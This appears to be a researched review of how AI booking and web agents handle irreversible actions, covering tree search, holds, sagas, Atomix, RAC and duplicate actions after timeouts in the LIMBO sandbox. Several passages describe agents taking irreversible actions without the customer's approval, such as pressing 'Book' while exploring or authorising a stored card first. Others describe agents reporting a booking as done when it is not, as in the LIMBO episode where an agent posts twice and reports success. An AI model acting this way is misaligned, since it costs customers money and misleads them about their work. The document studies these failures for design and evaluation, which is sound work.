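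The agent took an action that the answer key did not call for in 5.6% of conversations with simulated users and in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group. In a reservation system, some of those extra actions would be wrong bookings, so tests with simulated users may undercount wrong bookings. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Human customers were more often the cause than simulated ones, usually through ambiguity, a misunderstanding or a request that they only partly carried out.

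These findings come from shop tasks and an agent more than two years old, so the exact rates may not apply to flights or to current models. But the difference in how often users asked questions is still relevant to repairs. Simulated users did so in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. Mia Li's agent detected its mistake only because she asked when her flight left. If real travellers ask such questions half as often, more wrong bookings will go unnoticed until the day of departure, when the agent can no longer cancel them for free.

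## Agents that try an action and go back

Most of the agents described so far can take back a booking only by cancelling it. Agents that use tree search can also take one back without cancelling, because the software around them can return the whole website to an earlier state in the middle of a task. In tree search, an agent tries several actions from the same page, scores the resulting pages and continues from the best one. The method's results depend on whether the agent can undo what it tries.

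### Tree search on copies of websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to show that tree search helps agents on realistic websites. They used two benchmarks, WebArena, which has 812 tasks, and VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that also involve images. Both are built from working copies of sites such as an online shop and a forum. Testers run these copies on their own machines, so they can reset the sites at any time.

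The search keeps a list of pages that the agent has reached but not yet examined, and repeats four steps:

1. The software takes the highest-ranked page off the list and brings the agent back to it.
2. A language model scores the page.
3. If the score is high enough, or the agent has examined 20 pages, the search stops and the agent goes to the best page found.
4. Otherwise the agent picks up to five promising actions and carries out every one of them. The resulting pages join the list, each ranked by the score of the page it came from.

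The score of page $p$ is

$$v_p = f_v\big(I, \{o_1, \dots, o_p\}\big) \in [0, 1]$$

where $I$ is the user's request and $o_1, \dots, o_p$ are the pages seen on the way. The model judges whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the software averages 20 such verdicts.

To return to an earlier page, the software resets the site and replays the actions that led there. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

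With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the rate rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent could examine five pages at each step, and to 37.0% when it could examine 20. The method is slow because it can need up to 20 times as many model calls. Koh and colleagues warn that an agent on real sites would have to avoid "destructive" actions, which are hard to reverse, such as placing an order in an online shop.

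### A search that includes the "Book" button

Suppose a customer wants a hotel room for one night with breakfast, for under $150. The agent is looking at Hotel A, which has a non-refundable room for $130, and the site has already stored the customer's card. The agent picks three actions: open the list of room types, open the page for Hotel B, and press "Book".

Under Koh and colleagues' algorithm, the agent carries out all three actions before the model scores any of the resulting pages. The confirmation page shows that Hotel A's room comes without breakfast, so that page scores 0. Hotel B offers breakfast at $140 and scores highest, so the agent goes there and books.

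On a copied site, the reset after the trial erases the booking at Hotel A, so the customer ends up with only the right room. On the real site, the agent can reopen the search page, but the first booking remains, so the customer has two rooms and has lost $130.

A reset in the middle of a task leaves no record of the first booking, so the final database would look as if the agent had booked only Hotel B. Even strict scoring, which fails Mia Li's repaired run, would not detect the first booking here.

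Each time an agent replays its actions to return to a promising page, it also repeats any booking it made on the way there. The sandbox has erased the earlier booking by then, but a real hotel would have two reservations for the same guest.

Tree search could still be used for the earlier part of the task. Comparing hotels, opening room descriptions and changing filters only read information, so an agent can abandon them freely. Koh and colleagues break down their gain by website and by difficulty, which doesn't show how much of it came from undoing changes that would be permanent on a real site. The gain from browsing could well carry over to a real travel site, unlike any gain from trying "Book" and going back.

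The method suits programming better than hotel booking, where there is no saved snapshot to restore. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a snapshot of the code at each point the agent may want to revisit, and restores it when the agent returns. The agent fixed 54.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 43.3% for a rival method trained from the same model.

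### WebOperator

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adapts tree search to sites where some actions are permanent. It divides a website's state into temporary state, which includes the scroll position, open tabs and half-filled forms, and persistent state, which includes the site's database and the browser's cookies. It classes actions that change persistent state as destructive and those that change only temporary state as safe.

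On the page for Hotel A, a WebOperator agent would first use a language model to score the three proposed actions, before trying any of them, by how far each would advance a checklist of subgoals. This step alone removes the worst feature of the older algorithm, which scores "Book" only after pressing it.

Next, a simple program flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key as possibly destructive, but exempts buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It would flag a "Book" button, and the agent would generally delay clicking it while safe actions remained.

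To go back, the agent first tries to reach the earlier point in a second browser tab. It opens the nearest earlier page that has its own address and stays the same after a refresh, then replays the few steps from there. At each step, the software compares the part of the page around the next button or field with a saved copy. If they differ, it closes the second tab and leaves the original unchanged.

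After each action, the software checks the requests the browser sent to the site. A GET request normally just fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the agent presses "Book" and the browser sends a POST request, the software marks all the earlier pages as unreachable and makes the confirmation page the root of a new search tree. The agent can still look for a way to cancel, but it no longer assumes that it can undo the booking.

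The guess before acting matters most, because the network check comes too late to prevent a purchase, but the guess would miss some bookings on travel sites. The program treats every action as safe if the user isn't logged in, although many hotels accept bookings from guests without an account. It also treats links as safe, so it would miss a "Reserve now" link. The second tab doesn't help in these cases, since a booking made in either tab reaches the same hotel.

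False alarms are also common, since only about 37% of the actions the program flagged were destructive. That figure does not measure how many destructive actions the program missed, which would be more useful to know for bookings.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search on the same model. About 40% of the successful runs went back at least once. To find out which parts helped, Dihan and colleagues added them one at a time on a smaller set of 155 tasks:

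| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 85 | 54.84% |
| Plain tree search added | 80 | 51.61% |
| Handling of destructive actions and faster return added | 80 | 51.61% |
| New rule for choosing the next action added | 91 | 58.71% |
| Trial return in a second tab added | 93 | 60.00% |

Handling destructive actions did not change the total number of successes. There were four more on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so permanent changes can't explain the four losses there, which are probably due to chance. The larger gain came from the rule for choosing the next action, but that rule both delays destructive actions and changes when the agent decides to stop, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of delaying destructive actions.

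Small differences in this table also deserve little weight. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed GPT-5.5's runs on a similar set of 165 tasks. The automatic scorer had counted some successes as failures, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do much better. In *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna completed 74.0% of 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified, a later version of the benchmark, using both a search tool and a browser. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports that GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its maker's coding tool, tied at 62.3% on a newer set of tasks. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't show whether tree search would still help such models.

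Researchers are still building agents that go back. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) follows one line of action as far as it can, then returns to the nearest earlier screen with an untried action. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) goes back by reopening the earlier page's web address. This restores what the browser shows but would not cancel a hotel booking.

### Predicting the result instead

An agent can also predict what an action would do. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, in which a language model describes how the page would change after each proposed action. A language model then scores the predictions using a second prompt. The agent carries out only the action with the best score, so it never has to go back.

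An agent that just took the next likely step succeeded in 17.6% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, WebDreamer in 23.6% and real tree search in 26.2%. All three used GPT-4o. WebDreamer, which predicts the results of actions instead of trying them, achieved about 70% of tree search's improvement over the first agent and was four to five times faster than tree search. A shopping task took about three minutes with WebDreamer and 13 with tree search.

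WebDreamer also worked on real websites, where Gu and colleagues could not run tree search because no one can reset the sites. On 100 tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, it raised the success rate from 26.0% to 37.0%. Predicting two or three steps ahead worked worse than predicting one, because the model's predictions began to include buttons that the page would not have.

The hotel customer would pay nothing if the model only predicted that "Book" leads to a confirmation page. But the model can't predict a fee that appears only at checkout, and it might score the predicted confirmation as a completed task, in which case the agent would click "Book" on the real site.

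Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, measured more directly what a real trial is worth. Their agents worked in virtual machines, which the software could save and restore exactly. At each step, a model acting as judge chose among three proposed actions. It saw either the actions alone, WebDreamer's predictions, or genuine screenshots of what would happen. The success rates on 360 desktop tasks, with Qwen3-VL-32B and looking two steps ahead, were:

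| What the judge saw | 15-step limit | 50-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| Predicted results | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| Real results | 48.0% | 50.6% |

Perfect knowledge of the next two steps added only three or four points. When the agent also had a written tutorial for the task, the advantage disappeared: it scored 57.4% with the judge alone and 57.7% with real screenshots under the longer limit. The judge often could not tell whether a task was finished, even when it could see the outcome. These were open models of moderate size doing office work, so a stronger model might make better use of the screenshots, but the result suggests that an agent with good instructions may lose little by giving up real trials.

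Training the judge may help more than giving it predicted screens. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank proposed actions by showing it which ones matched recorded correct steps. The model raised agents' success on a set of Android phone tasks by 5.8 to 16.4 points, depending on the agent. Adding predicted screens to its training and input changed its ranking accuracy by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A travel company could train such a judge on past bookings, without any agent pressing "Book" to learn what happens.

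### Repeated attempts when bookings remain

Some methods repeat the whole task and keep the best attempt. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 attempted each desktop task ten times and a judge compared summaries of the attempts. The success rate rose from 62.6% for a single attempt to 69.9%, and reached 72.6% when the attempts were split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

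Unlike pass@k, this method needs a judge to pick the right attempt, but both assume that the other attempts have no lasting effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues state that their method needs independent attempts from the same starting state, and they mention shopping carts as one place where attempts could interfere with each other.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts to book one hotel room on a real site, and the hotel has two rooms left. The agent books both rooms in its first two attempts. On the third, it finds the hotel full and books a worse hotel across town. The judge picks the first attempt, but the customer has three reservations. The third attempt failed because of the first two, so it is poor evidence of how well the agent books. In another case, an agent on its second attempt might see the first booking in the customer's account and conclude that it had nothing left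 to do.

If each of $k$ attempts makes a booking and the customer keeps one, the expected loss from the rest is

$$(k - 1)(1 - q)\,\ell$$

where $q$ is the share of surplus bookings that the customer can cancel free and $\ell$ is the loss on each of the others. With ten attempts, $q = 0.4$ and a loss of $200, that comes to $1,080. In the sandbox, an extra GPT-5 attempt cost about 72 cents.

Koh and colleagues raised a related objection to having an agent make several complete attempts and choosing the best one. The judge can't assess an attempt until the agent has finished it, so it is harder to stop a destructive action in time. This method also did worse than tree search in their test, levelling off at about 30% after seven attempts, compared with 37.0%.

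An agent can keep much of the benefit by stopping every attempt at the payment page. The judge then compares ten proposed bookings, and the agent completes one. This works only if the payment page shows the full price and the cancellation terms, and if the room is still available when the judge decides. A hold on the room could guarantee its availability.

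## Interfaces that reserve first and confirm later

Some suppliers offer a reserve-then-confirm interface, which splits a booking into a hold and a later confirmation. A hold is a temporary claim on a seat, room or table that lapses unless someone confirms it in time. An agent that picks the wrong flight can let the hold lapse instead of cancelling a ticket. It therefore has some of the freedom to undo mistakes in a real reservation system that it would have in a sandbox.

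### From offer to confirmed booking

An agent usually begins with an offer, which is a price for a particular seat, room or tour under stated terms. An offer may guarantee very little. One seller of Swiss mountain tours refreshes its list of available places every four hours, so Swiss Activities' *Booking process* advises developers to reserve a place before taking payment.

A hold commits the supplier to keep the place free for a set time, but the customer can still withdraw. Confirmation commits the customer too. A hold expires if nobody confirms it in time, and the agent can also cancel it early.

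| State | Who has a commitment | What the customer can count on | For how long | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Usually nobody | Often nothing | Until the seller changes it | None |
| Hold | The supplier | The place, and sometimes the price | From minutes to weeks | Often none, sometimes a fee |
| Confirmed | Supplier and customer | The place and the price, under the terms of sale | Until the trip | The full price, now or later |
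| Expired | Nobody | Nothing | Does not apply | Any fee for the hold |
| Cancelled | Nobody, apart from any fee still due | Nothing | Does not apply | Little or nothing for a hold, possibly the whole fare after confirmation |

### A flight, a tour and a restaurant table

Duffel lets other companies' software search for and book flights. Its *Holding Orders and Paying Later* gives the example of an employee who wants to keep a seat while a manager approves the trip. Each offer has a field showing whether the customer must pay at once. If the customer can pay later, the agent can create a "hold" order, which includes the passenger's name and date of birth but no payment.

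A held flight can have two deadlines, one for the price and one for the seat. In Duffel's example, the airline guarantees the price until 1 June and holds the seat until 20 June, so the fare can change during the last 19 days. Other offers hold the seat without guaranteeing the price at all.

The agent confirms the order by paying the current price. Duffel's *Payments* lists the reasons a payment can be refused, including a missed deadline, an earlier cancellation and a change to the flight. If the agent does nothing, the airline releases the seat at the deadline and the order lapses. Duffel later extended holds to more than 200 airlines, including Delta and Turkish Airlines, according to its *Hold Order & Pay Later Support Expanded Across 200+ Airlines*.

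Many sellers of tours and attraction tickets share a standard called OCTO. As Klook, a travel booking platform, describes it, the agent checks availability, creates a booking with the status "ON_HOLD", and confirms it after collecting the customer's payment and contact details. The agent can request a hold length in minutes, up to a limit set by the supplier or the platform, and can ask for an extension. In *Bookings*, the guide to Ventrata's ticketing system, which uses the standard, the sample hold is 30 minutes.

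Cancelling is easy before confirmation and may be impossible afterwards. At Travel Curious, which connects tour operators with resellers, an agent can cancel a pending booking and safely repeat the request. Once the agent has confirmed, the operator's policy decides whether the customer can cancel. Klook similarly allows a cancellation only if the booking is marked as cancellable and the cut-off time has not passed, according to its *Endpoint & Capabilities*.

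Restaurant holds are shorter. *Reserve Reservation*, from the website-building company Wix, describes a ten-minute table hold while the customer enters names and contact details. Trying to confirm an older hold returns an error. Confirmation completes the reservation immediately at some restaurants, but at others it only sends a request that the owner must approve. TableCheck's *Booking v1*, for another restaurant system, recommends blocking the table during checkout but does not require it.

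These differences in length affect which mistakes an agent can catch. Ten minutes is enough to reread the date and the party size, but probably not enough for a customer to consult five friends.

### A "yes", a confirmation and an authorised payment

A booking can look settled when the customer says "yes", when the supplier confirms it, or when the bank authorises the payment, but any one of these can happen without the other two.

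In Booking.com's guide *Create orders*, the software previews the order, asks the traveller to confirm it, and then creates it. When the traveller confirms, the hotel has not yet committed to the booking. The preview supplies a token that is valid for 15 minutes, according to Booking.com's *Orders FAQs*. This time limit does not mean that the token holds the booking, and the guide warns that prices and availability can change. For car rentals, the guide also tells developers to check the live status before telling the traveller that the order is confirmed.

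A supplier can confirm a booking without payment. Google's *Reservations End-to-End examples* include a request for a restaurant table for two with immediate confirmation and no prepayment. An agent that sent such a request could get a confirmed table without the customer's agreement or an authorised payment.

Payment has several steps. PayPal's *API Reference Overview* lists separate operations for the payer's confirmation, the authorisation of a payment and its capture. Authorisation approves the charge and usually sets the money aside, and capture collects it. An agent with access to a stored card could authorise $280 for a hotel room before asking the customer, and then find that the hotel is full.

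The word "confirmed" in an agent's message can mean several things, and status fields can be ambiguous too. Duffel's orders have a field that shows whether a hold is awaiting payment. It is "false" both after the customer has paid and after an unpaid hold has expired. Duffel's *We now include data on when an Order was paid for* announced a new field with the time of payment, which distinguishes the two cases. An agent that read only the older field could mistake an expired hold for a paid booking and send the customer to the airport without a ticket.

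A reserve-then-confirm interface also raises the question of when the agent should ask for permission. Under τ-bench's policy, the agent would have to ask once for the hold and again for the payment. If the hold is free, placing it before asking may be more useful, because the customer can then approve a seat that is still available. The agent would still need separate approval for the payment.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes Talea, a design that connects offers, permission and payment. Every acceptance refers to the exact version of the offer, and every confirmation to the exact acceptance. An agent therefore cannot use approval of an old price to accept a new one.

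In their example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. One hotel offers 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each. The airline's software sets aside 72,000 dirhams before it sends the acceptance, and the hotel allocates the rooms when it confirms. This reverses the order of an airline hold, since the buyer commits money before the supplier commits rooms. If the hotel doesn't reply by its deadline, the airline keeps the money set aside, because a confirmation may already be on its way.

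Eberhardt and Habiba checked these rules in a simplified model of two deals and found no violations in any of the several hundred states the model could reach. When they changed the model to release the money at the deadline, the airline could spend it elsewhere and be unable to cover a booking the hotel had confirmed. The commercial part of Talea is still a design, so the checks tested its logic, not its performance with real hotels.

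### What a hold changes for an agent

A hold usually moves the commit point from reservation to payment. Suppose Mia Li's agent holds the 6 a.m. flight to Seattle, and she then asks when it leaves. If that's too early for her, the agent can drop the hold and reserve the evening flights instead. Her card hasn't been charged, and she hasn't used up a travel certificate on the wrong fare.

A hold does not help with a mistake that the customer notices after the agent has paid. If Mia Li asks the next day about the departure time, what she can recover depends on the terms of the fare, as with any other ticket.

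An interface that reserves first and confirms later does not help when the supplier offers no hold. Duffel advises developers to check whether each offer can be held, even at airlines that normally allow holds. The museum ticketing system gomus has a separate reservation step for tickets and events but not for guided tours. An agent that can hold most of a trip may still have to buy one part outright.

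A hold that reserves the seat but not the fare leaves the customer exposed to price changes. If an agent holds a $120 seat and the fare rises to $145 before it pays, the customer pays $25 more than if the agent had bought at once, even though it chose the right flight. The final fare can also depend on the payment method, so Duffel's *Getting An Accurate Price Before Booking* explains how to reprice an unpaid hold for a particular method.

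Correcting a held booking may require a new hold. Travel Curious' *Holds, Bookings & Cancellations* says the booking must match the hold exactly, including the price and the number of travellers. If an agent holds two places on a tour and then learns that a third person is coming, it needs a new hold for three, and the tour may no longer have enough space.

### New ways to fail

An agent that holds a ticket can fail to confirm it later, which can't happen when it buys the ticket in one step. A language model does nothing between calls, so other software has to call it before the hold expires. If the conversation ends after the hold and no reminder is set, the seat goes back on sale. The customer may not find out until much later, particularly if the agent described the flight as "booked".

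Agents can also hold more than the customer needs. If an agent holds the last room at each of three small hotels while the customer decides, other travellers may book elsewhere, and the hotels the customer turns down may be left with empty rooms. Short time limits reduce this harm, but they make it more likely that a hold will lapse before the customer decides.

The offer may change while the agent waits to pay. Duffel does not notify developers of schedule changes to a held order until someone has paid for the order. If the airline has changed the flight, Duffel rejects the payment and the agent has to create a new order. The rejection stops the agent from paying for an itinerary the customer never saw.

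A changed price is riskier. If the agent sends the old price, Duffel returns an error, and the agent can retrieve the new price and try again. An agent that treats the error as a routine technical fault may pay $310 for a flight that the customer approved at $250. The error protects the customer only if the agent asks them to approve the new price before paying it.

### What a hold is worth

Some suppliers charge for a hold, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often it would prevent a loss. Let $e$ be the chance that the agent reserves the wrong thing, $c$ the chance that someone catches the error before the hold expires, and $L$ the loss that the hold would then avoid. Without a hold, the expected loss from errors is $eL$. With a hold at price $h$, it is $h + e(1-c)L$. The hold is worth buying if

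$$h < e \times c \times L$$

For an agent that makes an error in 15% of bookings, catches 80% of the errors in time and would otherwise lose $200 on each, the limit is 0.15 × 0.8 × $200, or $24. If the hold lasts only ten minutes and the chance of catching an error falls to 50%, the limit is $15.

$L$ is the loss compared with the customer's next best option. If the agent could buy a ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours and would discover the error within that time, a hold avoids little or no loss and is hardly worth paying for, even if the agent makes many errors.

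The simple formula leaves out the costs of waiting. If $d$ is the expected rise in price before payment, $f$ the chance that the agent forgets to confirm, and $F$ the cost of a lapsed hold, the condition becomes

$$h < ecL - d - fF$$

The $24 limit falls to $12 if the price is expected to rise by $6 and there is a 4% chance of forgetting and losing $150.

A tester can estimate the product $e \times c$ by counting repaired runs, because each contains an error that someone caught. In the earlier invented example, a hold would be worth as much as the average loss from repairs, or up to $30 if customers could not cancel any bookings for free and up to $18 if they could cancel 40% of the mistaken ones for free. The estimate assumes the agent would make and catch errors at the same rate with holds as without them. An agent told that holds are free might well check less carefully before placing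 one.

### Trips with several bookings

The parts of a trip depend on one another, since a hotel room in Berlin is of little use without a flight there. An agent can book the parts in turn and cancel the earlier ones if a later one fails (the saga pattern), or it can hold every part before confirming any.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write a saga as a series of transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each with a compensating transaction $C_i$. If $T_j$ fails, the software carries out

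$$C_{j-1}, C_{j-2}, \dots, C_1$$

The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. The agent books the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, a train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight, paying whatever fees apply.

The cost depends on the order. If $p_j$ is the chance that part $j$ is the first to fail and $k_i$ is the cost of cancelling part $i$, the expected loss is

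$$\sum_{j} p_j \sum_{i<j} k_i$$

Suppose the Cologne hotel is full one time in ten and the other parts of the trip are always available. Cancelling the train costs $40, the Berlin hotel $60 and the flight $200. If the agent books the Cologne hotel last, the saga loses $300 in a tenth of its attempts, or $30 per attempt on average. Booking that hotel first avoids this loss. It therefore makes sense to start with the parts most likely to fail and leave those that are expensive to cancel until last.

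If the agent can hold every part of the trip for free, it can find out that the Cologne hotel is full before the customer pays for anything. In this example, it would be worth paying up to $30 in total fees to hold the three earlier parts.

The holds have to overlap, however. The customer can consider the whole trip only between the moment the agent places the last hold and the moment the first one expires:

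$$\text{time to decide} = \min_i(\text{expiry}_i) - \max_i(\text{start}_i)$$

Suppose an agent places a ten-minute hold on a restaurant table at 2 p.m. and a 30-minute hold on a tour at 2:05. The table's hold expires at 2:10, so the customer has five minutes to decide. If the agent holds the tour first and the table second, the customer has ten minutes. An example in Travel Curious' *Operator API v2 Capabilities API* avoids the problem by putting several bookings in one held order with a single expiry time, but this works only for products sold through the same system.

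Even when the agent has a hold on every booking, confirmation can fail halfway. The agent might pay for the flight and then find that the hotel's hold has lapsed. Confirming quickly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because no single call confirms both the flight and the hotel.

If the agent can hold all the parts except one, it can place those holds, buy the remaining part, and then confirm the held ones. If the purchase fails, it releases the holds. With two parts that it can neither hold nor refund, no booking order is safe, because the second purchase can fail after the first has gone through.

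### Atomix and the email that nobody can take back

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use a holiday booking in *Atomix* to show why no single recovery method suits every action. Their agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a fee for cancelling, and nobody can unsend the email.

Atomix is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It makes the reservations when the agent asks for them, but queues the email and sends it only if everything succeeds. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the reservations and discards the email. The hotel may still charge its fee, which Atomix reports as an unresolved effect. Atomix also cannot make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together unless the suppliers' own systems support it, for example through holds.

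One test used 500 workflows that should not have sent an email. Atomix sent none, and neither did software based on try-confirm-cancel, the general pattern behind reserve-then-confirm interfaces. A saga sent 400, because it could act only after the email had gone. But Atomix relied on a correct label for each action. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

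A separate test used the shop tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The test forced 30% of tool calls to fail, far more than in normal service. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Another method, which returns to a checkpoint and replays the agent's steps, completed 16, so the two were effectively tied. All the other methods, including the saga and try-confirm-cancel, completed between 0% and 7% of them.

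Try-confirm-cancel did much better in an artificial test that combined competing agents, faults and emails. At a 30% fault rate, 63% of its runs were clean, compared with 65% for Atomix and 17% with no protection. The benefit of confirming later thus depends heavily on the failures in the test. None of these experiments used real airline holds, so they are better evidence of how to coordinate an agent's actions than of how many wrong tickets a hold would prevent.

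### Tests of sagas

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM, their software for agents that use sagas, on scheduling problems about a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. In one, an accident near Boston airport triples travel times, and several models from early 2025 failed to revise the plan correctly. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the change by keeping a record of where everyone was. They illustrate its design with a travel example, but their experiments include no flight or hotel bookings, so the results do not show whether SagaLLM can cancel a partly booked trip.

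*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its software logs each tool call. After a failure, the software retries the call, looks for an alternative, and finally undoes all the earlier actions in reverse order. The language model does not have to plan the recovery.

On the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, RAC succeeded in 97% of runs, as did the researchers' repaired version of SagaLLM. An ordinary agent built with LangGraph, a common framework, succeeded in 82%, and adding recovery instructions to its prompt made no difference. A run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no unwanted effects, but RAC fully completed 81% of its runs. The airline in τ²-Bench charges no cancellation fees, so these results don't show what the recoveries would cost a real customer.

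Perera and colleagues also wrote a harder task in which the agent books separate flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three failed every time. This suggests that a more capable model does not guarantee reliable cancellation, though three attempts are too few to establish that the stronger model is worse.

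RAC treats a tool with no known undo action as harmless, so in the holiday example it would cancel the reservations but leave the customer with an email confirming a trip that no longer existed. It also marks an action as compensated once the cancellation call has run, even if the ticket was non-refundable. A saga therefore needs a record of how much each cancellation refunded.

### Scores with and without a hold

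A score earned with a single "book" tool does not predict how well an agent will use holds, because the test does not require several of the necessary skills. In τ-bench's airline domain, an agent never has to remember a payment deadline or decide whether a price change means it must ask the user to confirm again. Adding a hold tool would not be enough to test these skills, because the simulated clock never moves and so no hold would expire.

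In the earlier ranking example, agent A led agent B by 85% to 82% with free cancellation. With free holds, both agents would keep those scores if they always confirmed the right flight in time. If A forgot one confirmation in ten, its score would fall to 76.5% and B would lead.

Developers can practise the whole sequence of reserving and then paying with some real interfaces. Duffel's *Test your integration* describes a test route that reliably covers hold orders, and the test account has an unlimited balance. Tests of this kind can show whether an agent pays before the deadline, although again no real money is spent.

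An agent that scores well on a test with a hold tool may still book badly without one. It may have learned to reserve the first plausible flight immediately, to keep the seat, and to check details such as the date afterwards. This is sensible when holds are free, and the test would reward it. With an airline that only sells tickets outright, the same agent would buy the flight before checking the date.

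## When the agent cannot tell whether a booking went through

An agent asks an airline for a ticket, and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The airline may never have received the request, or it may have issued the ticket and only the reply was lost. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the ticket will be issued a minute or an hour later. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. Sending the request again could leave the customer with two tickets, and giving up could leave them with none.

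Expedia Group tells developers that a car hire booking may exist even if the request timed out or returned a server error, and that they shouldn't treat any error in the first 90 seconds as final. Most bookings go through within 30 seconds, but some take up to five minutes. Expedia advises developers to keep checking for half an hour before they phone the call centre. Intermediaries can also be unsure whether a booking exists. Duffel's *We've added a new error code* mentions requests that time out and leave an order on the airline's system that Duffel doesn't know about.

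This fault never arises in τ-bench, where every tool is a local function that always returns an answer.

### Why free cancellation hides the fault

Suppose the agent sends the request again, later finds two tickets, and cancels one for a full refund. The customer ends up with one ticket and pays for only one, so a scorer that checks only for the right booking passes the run. With a non-refundable fare, the same behaviour would have cost $280.

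Free cancellation also changes which choice is sensible. Let $\theta$ be the chance that the first request has succeeded or still will, $B$ the loss from a second ticket, and $N$ the loss from having no ticket. Sending the request again has the lower expected loss if

$$\theta B < (1 - \theta) N$$

If the second ticket is non-refundable, $B$ is $280. If having no ticket would cost the customer $120, the agent should resend only when $\theta$ is below 0.3. If the agent can cancel the second ticket free, $B$ is zero and resending is better at almost any value of $\theta$. A sandbox with timeouts and free cancellation would therefore reward an agent for resending at once.

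This reasoning assumes that someone notices the second ticket in time to cancel it.

### LIMBO and its ledger

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents carry out an action twice, using a sandbox called LIMBO. The sandbox simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then emails the finance team. LIMBO can inject any of twelve faults into a chosen request. For example, the request can time out before or after the service acts, or the network can deliver it twice. Li tested nine models in 25,930 episodes in total, each a single attempt at a task.

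LIMBO grades each episode from a ledger, a record of every effect that took place, including effects the agent later undid. For each effect $j$ that the task requires, let $n_j$ be the required number, $x_j$ the number that took place at any time, and $y_j$ the number still standing at the end. The two scores are

$$\text{task success:} \quad y_j \geq n_j \ \text{ for every } j, \text{ with no unrelated record damaged}$$

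$$\text{exactly-once success:} \quad \text{task success, and } x_j \leq n_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

If a customer wants one ticket and the agent buys two, then cancels one, $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 2. The episode counts as a task success but not as an exactly-once success. Li writes that "a refunded double charge was still charged." An agent that cancels neither ticket also gets credit for task success.

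The gap between the two scores was large for all four models in the main comparison:

| Model | Task success | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 100% | 59% |

A benchmark that reported only task success would rank these agents equally. But the figures cover only episodes with a fault, and in LIMBO's fault-free episodes the duplicate rate was 0.0%. In ordinary use, the gap between the agents would depend on how often requests go wrong. If one booking request in 200 hit such a fault, and a quarter of those led to a duplicate, one request in 800 would produce a duplicate.

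According to Li, *ReliabilityBench*, an earlier test of recovery, does not track whether a write that appeared to fail actually took effect. An agent that got past a timeout by holding the same flight twice could therefore count as having recovered.

### When checking helps

An agent's obvious response to a timeout is to look up whether the booking exists. How well this works depends on what happened to the request. The table shows how often LIMBO's agents produced a duplicate:

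| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two cases, an immediate check can show whether the request took effect, and the frontier models nearly always made one after a timeout. In the third case, the check finds nothing because the request has not taken effect yet. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5's request to publish a LinkedIn post timed out. It listed the recent posts, did not find its own, published again, checked that the post was there and reported success. The first request then took effect, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. In the fourth case, the agent receives a normal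 success message and has no reason to check.

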